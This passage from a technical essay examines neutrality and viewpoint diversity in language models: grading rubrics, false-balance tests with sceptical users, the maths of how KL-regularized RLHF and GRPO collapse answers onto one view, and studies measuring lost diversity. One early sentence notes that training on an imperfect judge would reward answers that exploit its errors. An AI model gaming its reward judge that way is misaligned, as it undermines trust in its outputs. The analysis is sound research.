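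- If the user asks for one side, a faithful one-sided answer counts as neutral, and a refusal counts as a failure.
- If the prompt contains a false premise or a pejorative description, the answer must correct it without leaning too far the other way.
- If the user asks what should happen, the answer must present the positions in a balanced way without steering the user.
- If the answer describes an open-ended question as nuanced, its content must be genuinely complex.

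The experts also wrote rules against treating a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equivalent. Two specialists then independently judged about 160 prompt-answer pairs. Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Measured against the experts' final verdicts, the automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86. F1 falls when a judge raises false alarms or misses cases. The judge is accurate enough to be useful in training, but training would also reward answers that exploit its remaining errors.

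*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) used these standards to grade four models on 3,135 prompts, and graded factual accuracy separately. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the neutrality test in 82.2% of its answers, but only 58.9% of its answers were free of false claims. GPT-5.5 scored lower on neutrality (74.8%) but higher on accuracy (91.1%). Newer models have since replaced both, but the contrast suggests that designers can't rely on a neutrality score to ensure accuracy.

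### When the user doubts the science

A model that handles a settled question correctly for a neutral user might still treat it as contested when the user expresses doubt. Cheon tested this in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) with three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The questions were about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, and the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 responses, Cheon measured how often the models used language that asserts the scientific consensus, hedges, or presents two sides as comparable.

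None of the models shifted to false balance. On climate, Llama's rate of consensus-asserting language nearly tripled, from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rose by 0.054, with a softer tone, and Mistral's barely changed. A separate judge that compared pairs of Llama's answers found the reply to the sceptic more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the change went beyond vocabulary.

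The results for vaccines were less reassuring. When the user was sceptical, Llama's corrections of climate myths asserted the consensus more (+0.133), but its corrections of vaccine myths asserted it slightly less (−0.050). In climate conversations where scepticism mounted over five turns, Llama's corrections of myths became firmer while its statements of basic facts became weaker, although this test used few questions. Mistral's answers may have stayed steady only because the model barely represented the user's scepticism internally. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones every time in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral.

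Larger models could behave differently, and counting phrases can miss false balance that comes from an answer's layout. Still, the study gives designers no reason to assume that models will produce false balance whenever a user is sceptical. Cheon did not test a reward for extra perspectives, which could teach a model to produce false balance even if it didn't before.

### Is the sorting itself partisan?

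Someone has to decide that the autism question is settled and that the fairness of the toll is not. Critics can call that decision political, and many users will probably agree when it goes against their own side. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites a 2018 survey in which 41% of left-wing respondents thought the BBC leaned right and 9% thought it leaned left. Among right-wing respondents, 50% thought it leaned left and 14% thought it leaned right. The objection also has some merit, because experts are sometimes wrong, members of a profession can share political sympathies, and a developer that controls the list of settled questions could add its own opinions to it.

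A model that treated every question as open would not be neutral, because it would favour whoever benefits from doubt. An industry facing unwelcome findings could get half of every answer devoted to its view by supplying one dissenting expert, and it would have the most reason to do so when the facts were clearest.

A developer can answer part of the objection by classifying individual claims instead of topics, and using criteria that don't depend on who benefits from a finding. It could ask whether independent studies with different methods agree, and whether specialists with different politics accept the result. Official endorsement is a poor substitute, because a new government can withdraw it without new evidence. As with the list of reasonable views, the developer should publish its reasons so that critics can challenge them.

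Even careful criteria leave some cases unclear. In a study by Wilde and colleagues, experts agreed much less on whether individual claims were true (0.39) than on neutrality (0.72). They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, for example whether the evidence was enough to support a claim about "most states". Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that another panel might produce different labels, and that a single label per case hides real ambiguity. A designer would do better to record how strongly the evidence supports a claim than to force every claim into "settled" or "contested".

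The objection is hardest to answer when a developer treats a moral question as settled. No experiment can establish that slavery is wrong. OpenAI's instruction that its models say so rests on a good moral judgement, but the company has to defend it as one and can't appeal to neutrality.

### A reward that depends on the question

Rewarding coverage equally on every question would train the model to mislead people about settled ones. Suppose the reference list for whether vaccines cause autism has two entries, "yes" and "no". In a group of four answers, two say only that there is no link, and each scores 0.5 for coverage. The other two present both views and score 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO gives the two-sided answers an advantage of +1 and the accurate answers −1.

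Giving coverage a small weight in the reward might not help. If coverage counts for 1% of the total and the four answers tie on everything else, the advantages are still +1 and −1, because GRPO calculates them only from how scores compare within the group.

The reward therefore has to depend on the kind of question:

$$r(x,y)=r_{k(x)}(x,y)$$

Here *k*(*x*) is the kind of question in prompt *x*, and each kind has its own scoring rule. For a settled question, the rule rewards a correct and clear answer and gives no credit for additional positions. For an open empirical question, the rule rewards covering the credible estimates and reporting how well the evidence supports them. For a value question, it gives the most weight to covering the positions and the reasons behind them. When the user asks for a one-sided argument, it gives the most weight to arguing the requested side faithfully and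 penalizes false claims.

A mixed question needs several of these rules. For the toll, the designer could give the judge model a list that separates the established result of the trial, the uncertain effect on shops, and the competing claims of the nurse and the parent. An answer would lose credit for presenting the trial result as one side's opinion or the nurse's exemption as a finding of the trial.

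The designer should classify the training prompts in advance and have people check the classifications, so that the policy can't influence which rule applies. Users' questions will arrive without labels, so the model will have to recognise the kind of question itself. Training prompts that share a topic but differ in kind should help. If "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" both appear in training, a policy that gives two sides whenever a prompt contains the word "vaccine" will lose reward on the first, and one that always gives a single verdict will lose reward on the second.

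## Why maximising a single reward narrows the views a model expresses

Even a reward that suits the kind of question can leave a model expressing only one view. Suppose a developer uses RLHF to train a model whose answers to the toll question each argue for one side, and 60% of the raters prefer the case for the toll. With the penalty strengths developers usually choose, the training objective is highest when nearly all of the model's answers support the toll, rather than about 60% of them.

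### The policy that scores highest

For a single prompt, the training objective with its KL penalty is a sum over the possible answers:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Exactly one policy maximises it. To construct that policy, take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by exp(*r*(*y*)/β), and divide by the total, *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to one:

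$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why no other policy does better, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$, and substitute the result into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change *Z*, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest at π\*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that training with a KL penalty is best understood as matching a target distribution. If that target is narrow, successful training produces a narrow policy.

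Dividing one answer's probability by another's removes *Z* and shows what shapes the target:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

The trained model's odds of giving one response rather than another equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the exponential of the difference in reward divided by β. When β is small, even a modest difference in reward therefore causes a large change in the odds.

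Here β always means the strength of the penalty. Dymetman often uses λ = 1/β instead, and some papers write β for this inverse, so a "large β" in those papers means a weak penalty.

### From 60–40 to near-unanimity

Suppose that each comparison pairs a case for the toll with an equally well-written case against it, and that raters choose the supportive one 60% of the time. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference:

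$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

A 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If the reference model supports and opposes the toll equally often, the odds in the target distribution are exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of support to opposition | Share of answers opposing the toll |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 31% |
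| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1 | practically none |

The model reproduces the raters' split at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 it supports the toll 98.3% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other side.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) state in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if a share *p* of raters prefers an answer to its alternative, the optimal policy gives that answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so ordinary training raises the raters' shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. With an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, the minority view gets about one answer in a million.

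A view can dominate a model's answers without having a large majority. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the rewards match these shares and the reference model gives each option equal probability, a model trained with β = 0.1 will choose the minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

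They blame the KL penalty, although removing it makes matters worse, because even a 51–49 split would then send every answer to the majority side. They argue that a single setting, β, controls both how closely the policy stays to the reference model and how strongly the objective rewards spread, since the divergence contains the policy's entropy. A developer who lowers β to let the model learn more from the reward therefore also lowers the value of variety. Consistent with this explanation, Mistral-7B gave more varied answers when they trained it on chat preferences using an objective with a separate weight for entropy.

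The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward changes the target exactly as halving β would, so a β that is safe with one reward model may be far too small with another. GRPO complicates this further because it rescales the rewards within each group.

Some sharpening is desirable. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If 60% of raters choose the clearer of two explanations and the rest read carelessly, a policy that writes the clearer one 98% of the time does roughly what a majority vote would do. But a nurse who prefers the case against the toll has not misread anything. Both situations produce a reward gap of 0.405, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

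### The influence of the reference model

Real reference models rarely assign equal probability to different views. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied the policy that perfect training would produce, given unlimited computing power and good data. They found two separate reasons for that policy to be narrow.

When two answers start with equal probability, a small difference in reward can make the ideal policy give one of them almost every time. At β = 0.001, a value cited as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an answer more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as likely as its rival. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor equals one, so their original odds remain whatever the value of β. If the reference model supports the toll in 90% of its answers and both sides earn the same reward, the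 ideal policy also supports it in 90%.

If the rewards favour one side and the reference model favours the other, β determines which side is more likely. Suppose the reference model supports the toll 90% of the time but opposing answers score 0.25 higher. The two sides are equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 9, or about 0.114. At β = 0.2 the target supports the toll 72% of the time, and at β = 0.05 only 6%. A designer who wanted balance would have to set β within a narrow range, and that range would differ from prompt to prompt.

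Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a lopsided reference model can make the trained model misrepresent raters' preferences even when the reward is perfect. They assume a reward that captures those preferences exactly, a policy flexible enough to represent any distribution, and β = 1, the value that reproduced the 60–40 split above. If the reference model supports the toll in only 1% of its answers, the trained model will support it in about 1.5%, although most raters prefer that side. They use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the policy practically disregards a preference that many people hold. This is usually the minority's preference, but it can also be the majority's, as here.

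Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and comparing their probabilities. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The smaller OPT-1.3B showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks as words are added.

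This is weaker evidence about viewpoints than it seems. A long case against the toll may be a thousand times less probable than a particular short case for it, but there are countless ways to write either. The share of a viewpoint is the sum over all the answers *V* that express it:

$$\pi^*(V)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(V)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y\in V\big]$$

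The reference model could therefore favour some responses over others and still be fair to both sides overall. By the formula, the target can favour one side even when both sides earn the same average reward, so a designer who compared only the averages would miss the imbalance. Suppose the reference model supports the toll half the time and every opposing answer has a reward of 0. Half of the supportive answers have a reward of 0.3 and the other half −0.3, so both sides average 0. At β = 1, the target supports the toll in 51% of answers. At β = 0.1, it does so in 91%, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the supportive answers with the higher reward.

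Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same broad family preserves the reference model's influence. GX-Chen and colleagues reversed the direction of the divergence, which many researchers expected to protect variety, and conclude that β, the rewards and the reference probabilities matter more than the direction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field's reliance on the standard penalty is a neglected cause of lost diversity. Their claim concerns tasks with checkable answers, where the aim is to keep several ways of reaching a correct solution, so it does not settle whether a different penalty would preserve a range of opinions.

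### Raters' taste for the familiar

The reward can favour text that the reference model is already likely to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias and connect with established findings in cognitive psychology. When they looked for this bias in existing preference datasets, raters tended to favour responses that a base model was more likely to write, even when the responses were matched on correctness, according to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026).

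A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose raters add a bonus of $\alpha\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to an answer's true merit $r_0(y)$, where α measures how much they like typical text. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_0(y)/\beta}$$

The bias raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. If the reference model writes two equally good answers in a ratio of 60 to 40, the ratio stays the same without the bias. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6, and the more familiar answer's share of the probability rises from 60% to 92%.

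Typicality bias can occur without disagreement among raters or a majority opinion. Raters who are neutral about the toll could narrow a model's answers just by preferring familiar phrasing and arguments. An argument about congestion is more familiar than one about when a hospital shift ends, so the bias may favour common reasons as well as common conclusions.

Collecting more preferences would not remove the bias, because more comparisons would teach the reward model the taste for familiar text more accurately. Training a model to imitate people directly does not create a comparable bias. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, two answers to the same question typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often for three of the models as for the people surveyed. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate.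 Narrow opinions are therefore not a fixed property of language models, although matching survey answers is a much simpler task than writing arguments.

### How training can overshoot

The formula for π\* describes the policy that ideal training would reach, and actual training may end at a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted answer with either number received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random starts. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favoured before training.

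They present this as support for their analysis, and the preference for 1 does fit it. But when rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the original odds, so a complete collapse must have another cause unless those odds were already extreme. The effect was smaller in their test on open-ended chat prompts. Ordinary GRPO reduced the variety of meaning in Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 0.220 to 0.193 on their scale, while the variety of wording rose.

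One possible cause is the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealised policy that chooses from a fixed list of outcomes. It learns in infinitely small steps, without sampling noise, and maximises only the average reward, which researchers call the expected return. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome *i* and $a_i$ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The odds between two outcomes then change at the rate

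$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, because a policy is trained more often on outcomes it produces more often. Suppose 50% of a policy's answers support the toll, 30% oppose it and 20% are off topic. Answers on either side earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both sides have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so support gains on opposition even though both earn the same reward. As support's share grows, it also receives larger updates than opposition, which widens the gap further.

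Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is too strong for most RLHF. In the toll example, the advantages shrink as the irrelevant answers disappear, so the drift slows. A KL penalty also counteracts the drift, and the objective's optimum becomes π\*, in which every answer keeps some probability. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty opposes the collapse but stress that it needs careful tuning.

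The researchers tested the idea on a grid with several equally good regions, where the policy moves one step at a time and is rewarded for where it stops. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of the four best regions, even with an entropy bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by the outcome's frequency in the group, the policy found all four, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was much smaller in four dimensions. The tests isolate the mechanism well, but arguments about a toll are far less distinct from one another than squares on a grid.

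The feedback loop matters most when developers leave out the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes this (β = 0) as common for tasks whose answers a program can check. Dymetman points out that infinitely many policies then maximise a pass-or-fail reward, including those that always give the same correct answer. The same would be true if a judge model only decided whether an answer about the toll was "fair".

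A policy may also be unable to represent the target. In Dymetman's smallest example, the policy writes strings of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string is valid if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 strings are valid. The policy chooses each digit by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot check the third against the first. The easiest way for it to produce valid strings is to repeat one digit. At β = 0.2, the best policy Dymetman found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The ideal target gives the other six valid strings about half of the probability. A policy with enough memory to represent that target still collapsed when the penalty was weak.

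Large language models remember far more than one digit, so the example is a poor guide to how severe the problem is in practice. But it suggests why one well-rehearsed argument might displace several others. A policy can learn to repeat one argument step by step, but to give several in the right proportions, it must assign the right probabilities at every point where they diverge.

### Every answer keeps some probability

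In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. In an appendix, they argue that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse because it keeps the probability of every possible action above zero.

The optimal policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model might write, because an exponential is always positive. But that probability can be too small to matter. With 60% support among raters and β = 0.01, the odds against an opposing answer are about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. If people asked the question a billion times a second, a single case against the toll would take about 13 years, on average, to appear.

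Deployed models already show gaps on a smaller scale. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when prompts called for a choice among equally likely options, more than 94% of the calls returned the same option. For some prompts, the favoured option led by more than 14 nats (units of natural-log probability), or odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution a model samples from, can't repair a gap this large. A temperature of 2 would halve a 14-nat gap to 7 nats, which still leaves odds of about 1,100 to 1.

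A designer can therefore usefully ask how many answers someone must read before seeing a second view. With 60% support for the toll and β = 0.1, a tester who draws 100 answers has an 82% chance of seeing at least one that opposes it. At β = 0.05, the chance is only 3%.

### When one answer holds several views

The derivation shows that a single reward concentrates the policy on high-scoring answers, but not what those answers contain. Suppose the policy can write a case for the toll, a case against it, or a survey of the debate, and the reference model does each equally often. If the survey scores 0.5 higher than the one-sided cases, then at β = 0.1 it makes up 98.7% of the answers. The policy looks collapsed, as any Overton-pluralistic model does, but nearly every reader learns about several views.

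Exponential weighting is thus a serious obstacle to distributional pluralism, but it may help with Overton pluralism. It need not prevent steerable pluralism, because the calculation applies to each prompt separately. A model that always supports the toll when asked for its opinion can still write the councillor's speech against it, if training rewards faithful speeches.

The calculation also assumes that the reward for each answer doesn't depend on what else the policy writes. Scoring answers as a set changes what training optimises, and several methods use this to spread viewpoints across answers.

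A designer who wants a good survey still has to account for the exponent, because it also affects which survey the model gives. On the five-item coverage list for the toll, the stock answer scored 0.8 and the answer about the night staff scored 0.6. If both start out equally likely, that gap of 0.2 makes the stock answer 7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and about 485 million times as likely at β = 0.01. The stock answer probably starts out more likely, because the reference model was trained on far more sentences about "valid points on both sides" than about hospital shifts and the first bus.

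## How much diversity post-training removes

The formula for the ideal policy gives the direction of a reward's effect, but how much diversity trained models have lost has to be measured. Estimates vary considerably because researchers have compared the answers with different baselines, and because counting words gives a different result from comparing meanings or sorting answers by the position they take.

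### Fewer views, or more views per answer?

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024), by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, is an early comparison that later studies often cite. It found that RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both across repeated summaries of the same text and across summaries of different texts. It found no meaningful difference in diversity when the model followed general instructions.

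Lake and colleagues examined what kind of variety was lost. They used 434 questions with contested yes-or-no answers and 50 that asked for open-ended information or advice, such as how to manage one's time. For each question, they drew five answers from a small model, Llama 2 7B, before and after Meta trained it for chat. On the contested questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where 1 means both use exactly the same words. The average answer also grew from 37 words to 412.

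Their explanation is that training removed poor answers and merged the useful ones. Some of the pretrained model's answers were worthless, such as a block of computer data in reply to an ordinary question. For the requests for advice, GPT-4 judged how much of each pretrained answer reappeared in a chat answer, and the pretrained answers that lost the most content tended to be the least helpful. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model shifted strongly towards "both" and took the same stance more consistently. For the toll question, the pretrained model's five answers would be something like two short arguments for the toll, one against it and two irrelevant replies, and the chat model would replace them with five copies of a long survey.

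This is good evidence that comparing answers with one another exaggerates the loss of views, but weaker evidence that every reasonable view survives. A long answer can cover a short one in very general terms, so "it could burden people on low incomes" might count as covering the night nurse's complaint. The stock answer about the toll would also be labeled "both". One of the contested questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where presenting both sides would be false balance.

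### The stage at which answers narrow

Comparing two models can't show which stage of post-training reduces diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could separate the stages because the Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models from each stage. They studied 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters and all from the same pretrained model.

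Two of the three training routes had the same three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same objective as RLHF but trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and no KL penalty, mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

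The routes differed in their data. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, imitated about 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. On the third route, RL-Zero, the pretrained model went straight to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks. A separate model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For *K* answers with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, their main measure was the average distance between pairs:

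$$D=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

The diversity score is 0 when all the answers have the same embedding and close to 1 when they are unrelated. The results below are for three of the tasks: PRISM (prompts on contested topics and values), WritingPrompts (story prompts), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Version of Olmo 3 | Contested topics | Stories | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
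| Pretrained | 0.408 | 0.540 | 0.172 |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.100 | 0.240 | 0.061 |
| Think, after DPO | 0.089 | 0.205 | 0.052 |
| Think, final | 0.091 | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 0.141 | 0.276 | 0.105 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.096 | 0.225 | 0.141 |
| Instruct, final | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.078 |
| RL-Zero, general rewards | 0.372 | 0.523 | 0.133 |

Averaged over all 15 tasks, Think lost 62% of the original diversity in fine-tuning and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages. The two kept similar amounts of their original diversity, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

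On contested topics, the difference between the two routes largely disappears. Fine-tuning removed 75% of the diversity in Think and 65% in Instruct, DPO removed another 11% from Instruct, and the final stage had little effect. A designer who adds a diversity reward during reinforcement learning may therefore start with a policy that has already lost most of its diversity. This is a serious handicap under GRPO. If every answer in a group supports the toll, the group contains no opposing answer that a scoring rule could reward and so make more probable.

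Karouzos and colleagues recommend imitating more than one or two teachers. Their evidence is suggestive, since Instruct regained a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost by the end of fine-tuning. But on PRISM it regained only about 13%, and DPO then removed all of that gain. Instruct also inherited Think's narrowing, so we can't tell from this comparison what broad data would have done from the start. We also can't learn much from the third stage about rewards learned from human preferences, because it mainly optimised something else.

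When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from reasoning before it answered, its diversity on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's learned weights and that turning off reasoning does not undo it. Their figures support this for contested topics, but not for summaries of Reddit posts, where diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 while quality fell sharply.

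### Different words for similar answers

Post-training made the models' wording more varied even as their answers became more similar in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues counted the distinct sequences of one to five words in each set of answers, adjusting for length. On PRISM, this score rose from 0.24 in the pretrained model to 0.74 in Think and 0.70 in Instruct. Over the same training, the Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different meanings among 16 answers, fell from 4.6 to 1.6. It is 1 when the answers all have the same embedding and 16 when they have nothing in common.

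Stories also became much more varied in wording but narrower in meaning, so a measure that counted words would record an increase in diversity. In the toll debate, for example, three answers might call the charge "complex", "multifaceted" and "hotly contested", then all list the same points.

But sentences that disagree can still have similar embeddings. "The charge is fair to night staff" and "the charge is unfair to night staff" probably do, because they concern the same people and use almost the same words. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They averaged the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction over all pairs, then subtracted the result from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers imply one another, 1 is neutral, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh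 implications.

On PRISM the score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04 in Think, and to 0.95 in Instruct. Think's answers may therefore still have made conflicting claims after their general meaning had converged. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these conflicts reflected different positions or just incoherence. The method also matches sentences by their place in each answer, so two answers that make the same points in a different order could score close to neutral, and 1.04 is barely above neutral. Sorting answers by the position they take, as Lake and colleagues did, gives a more direct result.

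### How much of the loss is lost mistakes

A model's answers to a sum become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones, and that loss of variety isn't a problem. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from real narrowing on six tasks with checkable results, by measuring diversity among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If diversity still falls among the correct answers, that fall can't be due to the removal of mistakes.

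| Task | Share of the fall that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, such as a required format | 83% |
| Mathematics problems | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Lake and colleagues were thus largely right about one of the programming tasks but much less so about instructions. In mathematics, the remaining narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical.

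No one has made this separation for contested topics, where there is no list of correct answers. Some of the variety on PRISM was certainly poor writing. A judge model preferred Think's and Instruct's answers to the pretrained model's 94% and 91% of the time, respectively. The RL-Zero version in the table kept 91% of the original diversity but won only 63% of its comparisons, so it probably kept many of the faults too. The total 78% fall in diversity on PRISM therefore includes both lost rambling and lost viewpoints, in unknown proportions.

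### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that people who get a narrow answer from one model often won't find another view by asking a second. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, chose 100 of them, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same embedding. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

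Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from all 25 models appeared to form two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the two groups were partly a product of how the answers were plotted. They collected 750 answers from 15 newer models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, though an answer could contain more than one comparison. In 2,150 answers from the original study, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. So the answers were heavily concentrated around one comparison, with many rarer ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

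A more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with too low a baseline, the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to unrelated requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they separated the ideas.

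Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of same-request pairs in one of the original tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety. Answers from current models are therefore two to three times as likely to be very similar as answers with different ideas. This effect is real but much smaller than the original baseline implied. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this point and describes the unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

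It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers. The river is an ancient metaphor, and many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use the data as a baseline.

They also argued that the remedy need not come from training. On the same twelve topics, they tried five rewordings of the request, each asking for originality in some way. In the most effective one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective number of independent directions of variation in the pooled embeddings from 44 to 120. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

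This shows that prompting can raise measured diversity, but not that it produces more ideas. The estimated number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. A model could satisfy an embedding-based diversity reward in the same way, by giving answers whose embeddings are further apart but which add no new view of the toll.

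Neither study settles how much diversity post-training removes. The main comparisons test finished chat models but not their pretrained versions, and the most detailed evidence concerns metaphors, slogans and product descriptions, not political or moral positions. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate or compare each example, and found that reward models and judge models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences diverged. This matters for rewards on contested questions, because a judge may be least reliable on the prompts where a designer wants several views.

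### When a model varies too much

Since people's opinions also cluster, the right amount of diversity depends on the population that a model is supposed to match. Skobelev and colleagues use a measure that can reveal errors in both directions. If *p* gives the shares of people who choose each answer and *q* gives the model's, they compare the chances that two independent answers match:

$$R=\frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

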